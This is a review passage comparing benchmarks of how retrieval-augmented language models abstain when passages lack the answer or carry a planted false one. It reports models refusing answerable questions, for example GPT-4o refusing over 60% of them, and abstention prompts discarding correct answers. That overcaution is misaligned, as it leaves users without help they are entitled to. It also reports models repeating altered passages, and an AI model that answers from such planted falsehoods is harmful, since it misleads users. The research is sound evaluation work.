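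None of the six models declined more than 45% of the English questions or 43.33% of the Chinese ones, even when ChatGPT judged the replies and accepted refusals phrased in different ways. ChatGLM2-6B named Germany as the country with the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, using figures from 2018. It also named Adam McKay, rather than the accepted answer, Jeymes Samuel, as the director of a planned film, *Irredeemable*, because a document reported that the studio had attached "writer-director Adam McKay" to it. The document never states that McKay will direct, but many people would have concluded the same, so not every failure is a clear misreading.

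The models did much better when a chunk contained the answer. With one such chunk and four without the answer, ChatGPT answered 76% of the English questions correctly.

Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, reran the test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. In some versions, software first turned the documents into a knowledge graph, a network of the people, things and relationships they mention. With the software's standard prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined 12.66% of the questions. With a prompt to use only the documents and refuse if they were insufficient, it declined 42.66%, the highest rate in the study. Neither model is recent, so the low rates are weak evidence about current systems.

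### Cautious models and discerning models

RGB sorted its chunks automatically by whether they contained the answer, but Thakur and colleagues used human annotators for their dataset, NoMIRACL. Thirty-one native speakers of 18 languages wrote questions after reading the openings of Wikipedia articles. For each question, a search returned up to ten passages, which the annotators judged for relevance. If none was relevant, the question became a negative. The dataset has 24,825 negatives and 31,232 answerable questions.

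The models only had to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", not answer the questions. The researchers tested up to 250 questions of each kind per language. On average, Mixtral wrongly replied "yes" to 17.4% of the negatives, Llama 3 8B to 26.8% and GPT-4 to 35.5%. Llama 2, Orca-2 and Aya-101 did so for more than 80%.

The models with the lowest false answer rates achieved them partly by abstaining more often, whether or not the passages contained the answer. Mixtral and Llama 3 8B also missed the answer in over 40% of the answerable questions. The last column below uses the researchers' breakdown of the English replies to compare the models more fairly. It subtracts the share of "yes" replies on negatives from the share on answerable questions, so a model that ignores the passages would score zero.

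| Model | "Yes" on answerable questions | "Yes" on negatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.8% | 42.4% | 52.4 |
| Mixtral | 78.8% | 27.2% | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.2% | 44.4% | 46.8 |
| Orca-2 13B | 98.0% | 87.6% | 10.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.0% | 97.6% | 2.4 |

GPT-4 and Mixtral distinguished the two kinds of question about equally well, but Mixtral had a higher threshold for replying "yes". Llama 2 70B barely distinguished them.

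Changing the prompt had a similar effect to changing the threshold of a fine-tuned reader. Thakur and colleagues tried three variations with Mistral-7B, again across all 18 languages:

| Prompt | False answer rate | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| Model told that it is an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% |
| Instructions repeated at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Model explains its reasoning before replying | 30.3% | 33.8% |

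The false answer rate varied by 26 points, but the sum of the false answer and false abstention rates stayed between 64 and 68. The new wording changed how often the model replied "yes" without making it much better at finding the answer. Fine-tuning on part of the dataset raised both rates for Mistral-7B. For Llama 3 8B, it raised the false answer rate by more than it lowered the false abstention rate.

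False answer rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest this is because these languages have small Wikipedias, so a search finds passages that are less related to the question and easier to reject. That may be part of the reason, but Mistral-7B also missed the answer in 58% of answerable questions in Swahili and 50% in Yoruba, compared with 8% in English. It seems to have replied "I don't know" more often in languages it understood poorly.

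A better prompt can sometimes reduce false answers with little loss of correct ones. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) tested three prompts in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, using a GPT-4o system on 500 answerable questions and 600 requests that it should not simply answer. On a collection built for TriviaQA, the second prompt raised the share of acceptable responses to those requests from 53.2% to 84.3%, while correct answers to the answerable questions stayed at about 88%. The third prompt was no better on the requests and lowered correct answers to 74.8%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several passages, the third prompt lowered correct answers from 49% to 16%.

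Only a sixth of those 600 requests are negatives in the sense used here. The framework, UAEval4RAG, also covers requests that are vague, nonsensical or dangerous, that rest on false premises, or that ask for things a text system can't supply, such as photos. To find questions that a collection can't answer, it takes key phrases from the collection, looks up recent news about them and has a language model write questions from the articles. It then searches the collection with each question and checks that the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. These questions were one of the easier categories. Three models from 2024 or earlier gave acceptable responses to 77–97% of them, but to only 17–70% of the vague requests.

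### Missing evidence and false evidence

A search can also return a passage that gives a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* compares this with missing evidence on the same questions, using three small open-weight models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, takes 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA and gives each question four contexts of five passages:

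- The supportive context fills all five places with passages that support the answer, repeating them as needed.
- The degraded context keeps three of those places and fills the other two with hard negatives.
- The missing context has five hard negatives.
- The misleading context has four hard negatives and one supporting passage in which a program has changed the answer.

For example, the altered passage for the question "Who sang 'I'm Gonna Run Away from You'?" replaces the original answer, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer. The program could make a clean change for only 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items, so the comparison of missing and misleading evidence uses only those.

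The table shows how often the models answered when the prompt told them to abstain if the context did not contain enough information.

| Model | Natural Questions: missing | Natural Questions: misleading | HotpotQA: missing | HotpotQA: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

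The paper's introduction says models answered at most 3% of the time when the evidence was missing, but its detailed results show no rate above 1%. When one passage was altered, models answered 41.6% of the time on average. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or number, and only 3% were correct.

These results, in which a small model abstained almost perfectly, are much better than those of Joren and colleagues (2025), who formalised the idea of sufficient context. In their test, large, strong models often made up an answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

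Whether answering from the altered passage is a mistake depends on what the model is supposed to do. It was instructed to use only the provided context, which states that Anne Archer sang the song. Shaier and colleagues consider the altered answer correct in this situation, but GRAB-RAG counts it as a failure, along with the true answer if the model gives it from memory. The 41.6% therefore measures how often a model answers from a false passage, unlike the false answer rates in this section, which come from passages that contain no answer.

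The models also had little chance of detecting most of the changes. They answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages, so they usually had no true answer to compare with the false one. Some changes were obvious, such as one that turned Indonesia's opponent, the Dutch Empire, into "Samuel Adams Brewery". In a sample of 200, the researcher judged 13% to be broken in this way. Leaving those out hardly changed the results.

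HotpotQA's lower rates for misleading evidence may not mean that the models detected the change. The researcher suggests that an altered name often breaks the link between the facts a question depends on. A simpler explanation is that these questions need two supporting passages and the misleading context includes only one. The evidence would be incomplete even if nothing were altered, so a model could abstain without detecting the change.

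FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark by Ming and colleagues, also includes unanswerable, counterfactual and inconsistent contexts. Peng and colleagues object that language models generated those contexts, so the benchmark can't show how a system would behave with its owner's documents.

### What caution costs

The instruction to abstain also stopped the models from answering some questions that the passages did answer. With supportive passages, it lowered the average answer rate from 91.7% to 79.3%. It turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been correct. Phi-4-mini answered only 56.2% of the Natural Questions items with supportive passages, so its good results when evidence was missing came partly from abstaining too much.

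The researcher also tested three ways to catch the altered passage. In the first, the model reasons about whether the context is sufficient before deciding. In the other two, the model also answers the question from memory, without passages. The memory check abstains if the model is at least 50% confident in its remembered answer and that answer differs from the one based on the passages. The contradiction check instead uses a separate model to compare the remembered answer with each passage, and abstains if any passage contradicts it.

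| Method | Misleading: answered | Supportive: answered | Supportive: known answers lost | Degraded: known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Memory check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

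"Known" answers are those the model got right from supportive passages when told to abstain if necessary. The 0.0% in the second row is therefore true by definition and doesn't show that the instruction had no downside.

The memory check prevented two-thirds of the remaining answers to misleading contexts but discarded half of the known answers. This loss is expected because the models remember so few answers. When the passage and the model's memory disagree, the memory is usually wrong, but the check abstains anyway. It also abstains when both answers are correct but worded too differently. The contradiction check avoids some of these losses, but it can't help when the model remembers the same wrong answer that the passage gives.

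### Refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also required models to identify what was wrong with the context. The researchers started with 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with one document, and 100 from GaRAGe, each with several. The leading models they tested had answered all of these well. Language models then edited the questions or documents to introduce one of six flaws: missing information, ambiguity, contradiction, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Keeping only the edits that every checking model approved left 1,600 single-document and 1,506 multi-document items. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample from the first set and 88.3% of a sample from the second.

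Each model had to answer or give one of six refusal codes, and a refusal counted as correct only if the code matched the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on single documents, with 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% on multiple documents, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with 47.4%.

Naming the wrong flaw counts as an error here, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that the model answered over half of the flawed items. Models often gave the code for missing information when the intended flaw was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. In one example, a question asks for a city's average income, but the context gives only two people's salaries. "Missing information" seems a reasonable description of that problem, but it is marked wrong. The researchers found that models were most consistently good at identifying missing information and almost never correctly identified the wrong level of detail.

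The requirement matters a lot for GPT-4o, which on single documents answered only 4.3% of the items it should have refused but gave the right code just 54.1% of the time. It also refused over 60% of the items it should have answered. Those items had slight flaws that a competent reader could resolve, so the rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary questions.

The multi-document scores do include real failures to abstain, and these were much more common than with single documents. The researchers also found that refusing and answering don't improve together as models grow. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy tripled from the 8-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter model, while its answer accuracy fell slightly.

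### Company questions with many instructions

The lowest recent rates come from *EnterpriseRAG*, whose queries are work requests in areas such as law, medicine and energy. Miao and colleagues added an average of about eight instructions to each query, on things such as format, tone and citations. The benchmark's missing-evidence section has 227 items, all in Chinese. Twelve came directly from logs, and the researchers constructed the other 215. Experts checked that the documents were on topic but lacked the necessary information.

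Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 13 models, refused 42.7% of these items. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 33.6%, GPT-4.1 refused 10.1%, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused 6.6%. A language model judged the replies, and two other judges gave almost the same rates for the four models the researchers compared. The main judge agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample.

Only two of the 13 models refused at significantly different rates on items with rules for handling evidence and items without them. This is a weak test of whether telling a model to refuse works, partly because the researchers did not assign the rules at random. The category also includes rules about citations and conflicting sources, so an item can count as having a rule without telling the model what to do when the answer is missing.

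The judge's instructions take the text-only view, although the model may have had no instruction to rely only on the documents.

Reasoning made more difference here than in the other tests. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's refusal rate was 18.1 percentage points higher than Qwen3-235B-Instruct's. In *RefusalBench*, giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens to think improved its refusal accuracy by less than 1 point, and in GRAB-RAG, reasoning before answering had little effect when the context was misleading. The two Qwen models also differ in their training, which may explain part of the gap.

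### Why the rates range from 7% to nearly 100%

The table compares how often models abstained when passages on the question's topic lacked the answer. The *RefusalBench* figure differs because it covers all six flaws and requires the right code.

| Test | One of the models tested | Form of the reply | Abstention rate (all models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB, English | ChatGPT | Free text, with a set sentence for refusals | 25–45% |
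| NoMIRACL | GPT-4o | "Yes" or "I don't know" | Under 20% to 83% |
| UAEval4RAG, questions outside the collection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Free text | 77–97% |
| *RefusalBench*, several documents | Claude Opus 4 | Answer or refusal code | At most 47% |
| GRAB-RAG, missing evidence | Phi-4-mini | Form with a field for the decision | 99–100% |
| *EnterpriseRAG* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Free text with many requirements | 7–43% |

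Model generation can't explain this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than the three small models in GRAB-RAG, yet it abstained less than half as often, although the tests were different. Newer models can do well on narrower tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5 abstained on about 84% of the questions that a radiology report did not answer.

A more likely reason for GRAB-RAG's high abstention rates is that its models had to write "answer" or "abstain" before anything else. Even without the instruction to abstain, they answered no more than 3.6% of the questions with missing evidence, except for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions (26.7%). Requiring the decision first may lead a model to check the evidence before composing an answer. None of these studies tested the same prompt with and without this requirement, so its effect is uncertain.

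Limiting the possible replies is not enough, since NoMIRACL allowed only two and many models still did badly. Its prompt may be part of the reason, because the instruction was to respond with one of the two replies "if any of the contexts answers the question", with no explanation that "I don't know" was for cases where none did.

Prompt wording had large effects in several of the tests. The instruction to abstain cut Phi-4-mini's false answer rate on Natural Questions from 26.7% to 1.0%, and changing the prompt shifted GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate in RGB by 30 points. These effects are large enough to reverse a ranking of models tested with different prompts.

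The passages also differ in how closely they resemble an answer. A report on the wrong Olympics contains the kind of fact the question asks for, so the model must check the year. A passage that only shares a few words with the question is easier to reject. In the legal test by Franzone and colleagues, models abstained 21 points less often with retrieved passages than with random ones. That difference is substantial but much smaller than the gap between GRAB-RAG and *EnterpriseRAG*, which both use passages on the question's topic.

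Some of the variation comes from how testers recognise refusals. In RGB's Chinese test, ChatGPT's rejection rate was 5.33% when only the set refusal sentence counted and 43.33% when a model judged the replies. Using the judge also made ChatGPT the best model in both languages, in place of Qwen-7B-Chat. In NoMIRACL, some replies neither answered nor refused. Llama 2 13B, for example, just repeated the question or the instructions for 65% of the English negatives. Scoring can't explain the low rates in *EnterpriseRAG*, though, because its three judges agreed closely.

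The kind of question may matter more there. GRAB-RAG's questions call for a single name, date or number, which a passage either contains or doesn't. A company's request for a summary or recommendation is more open, and related documents nearly always contain something useful for it. Having to meet eight other requirements may also make a model more likely to produce a full response. Miao and colleagues did not test simpler versions of the same requests, so this explanation is a guess.
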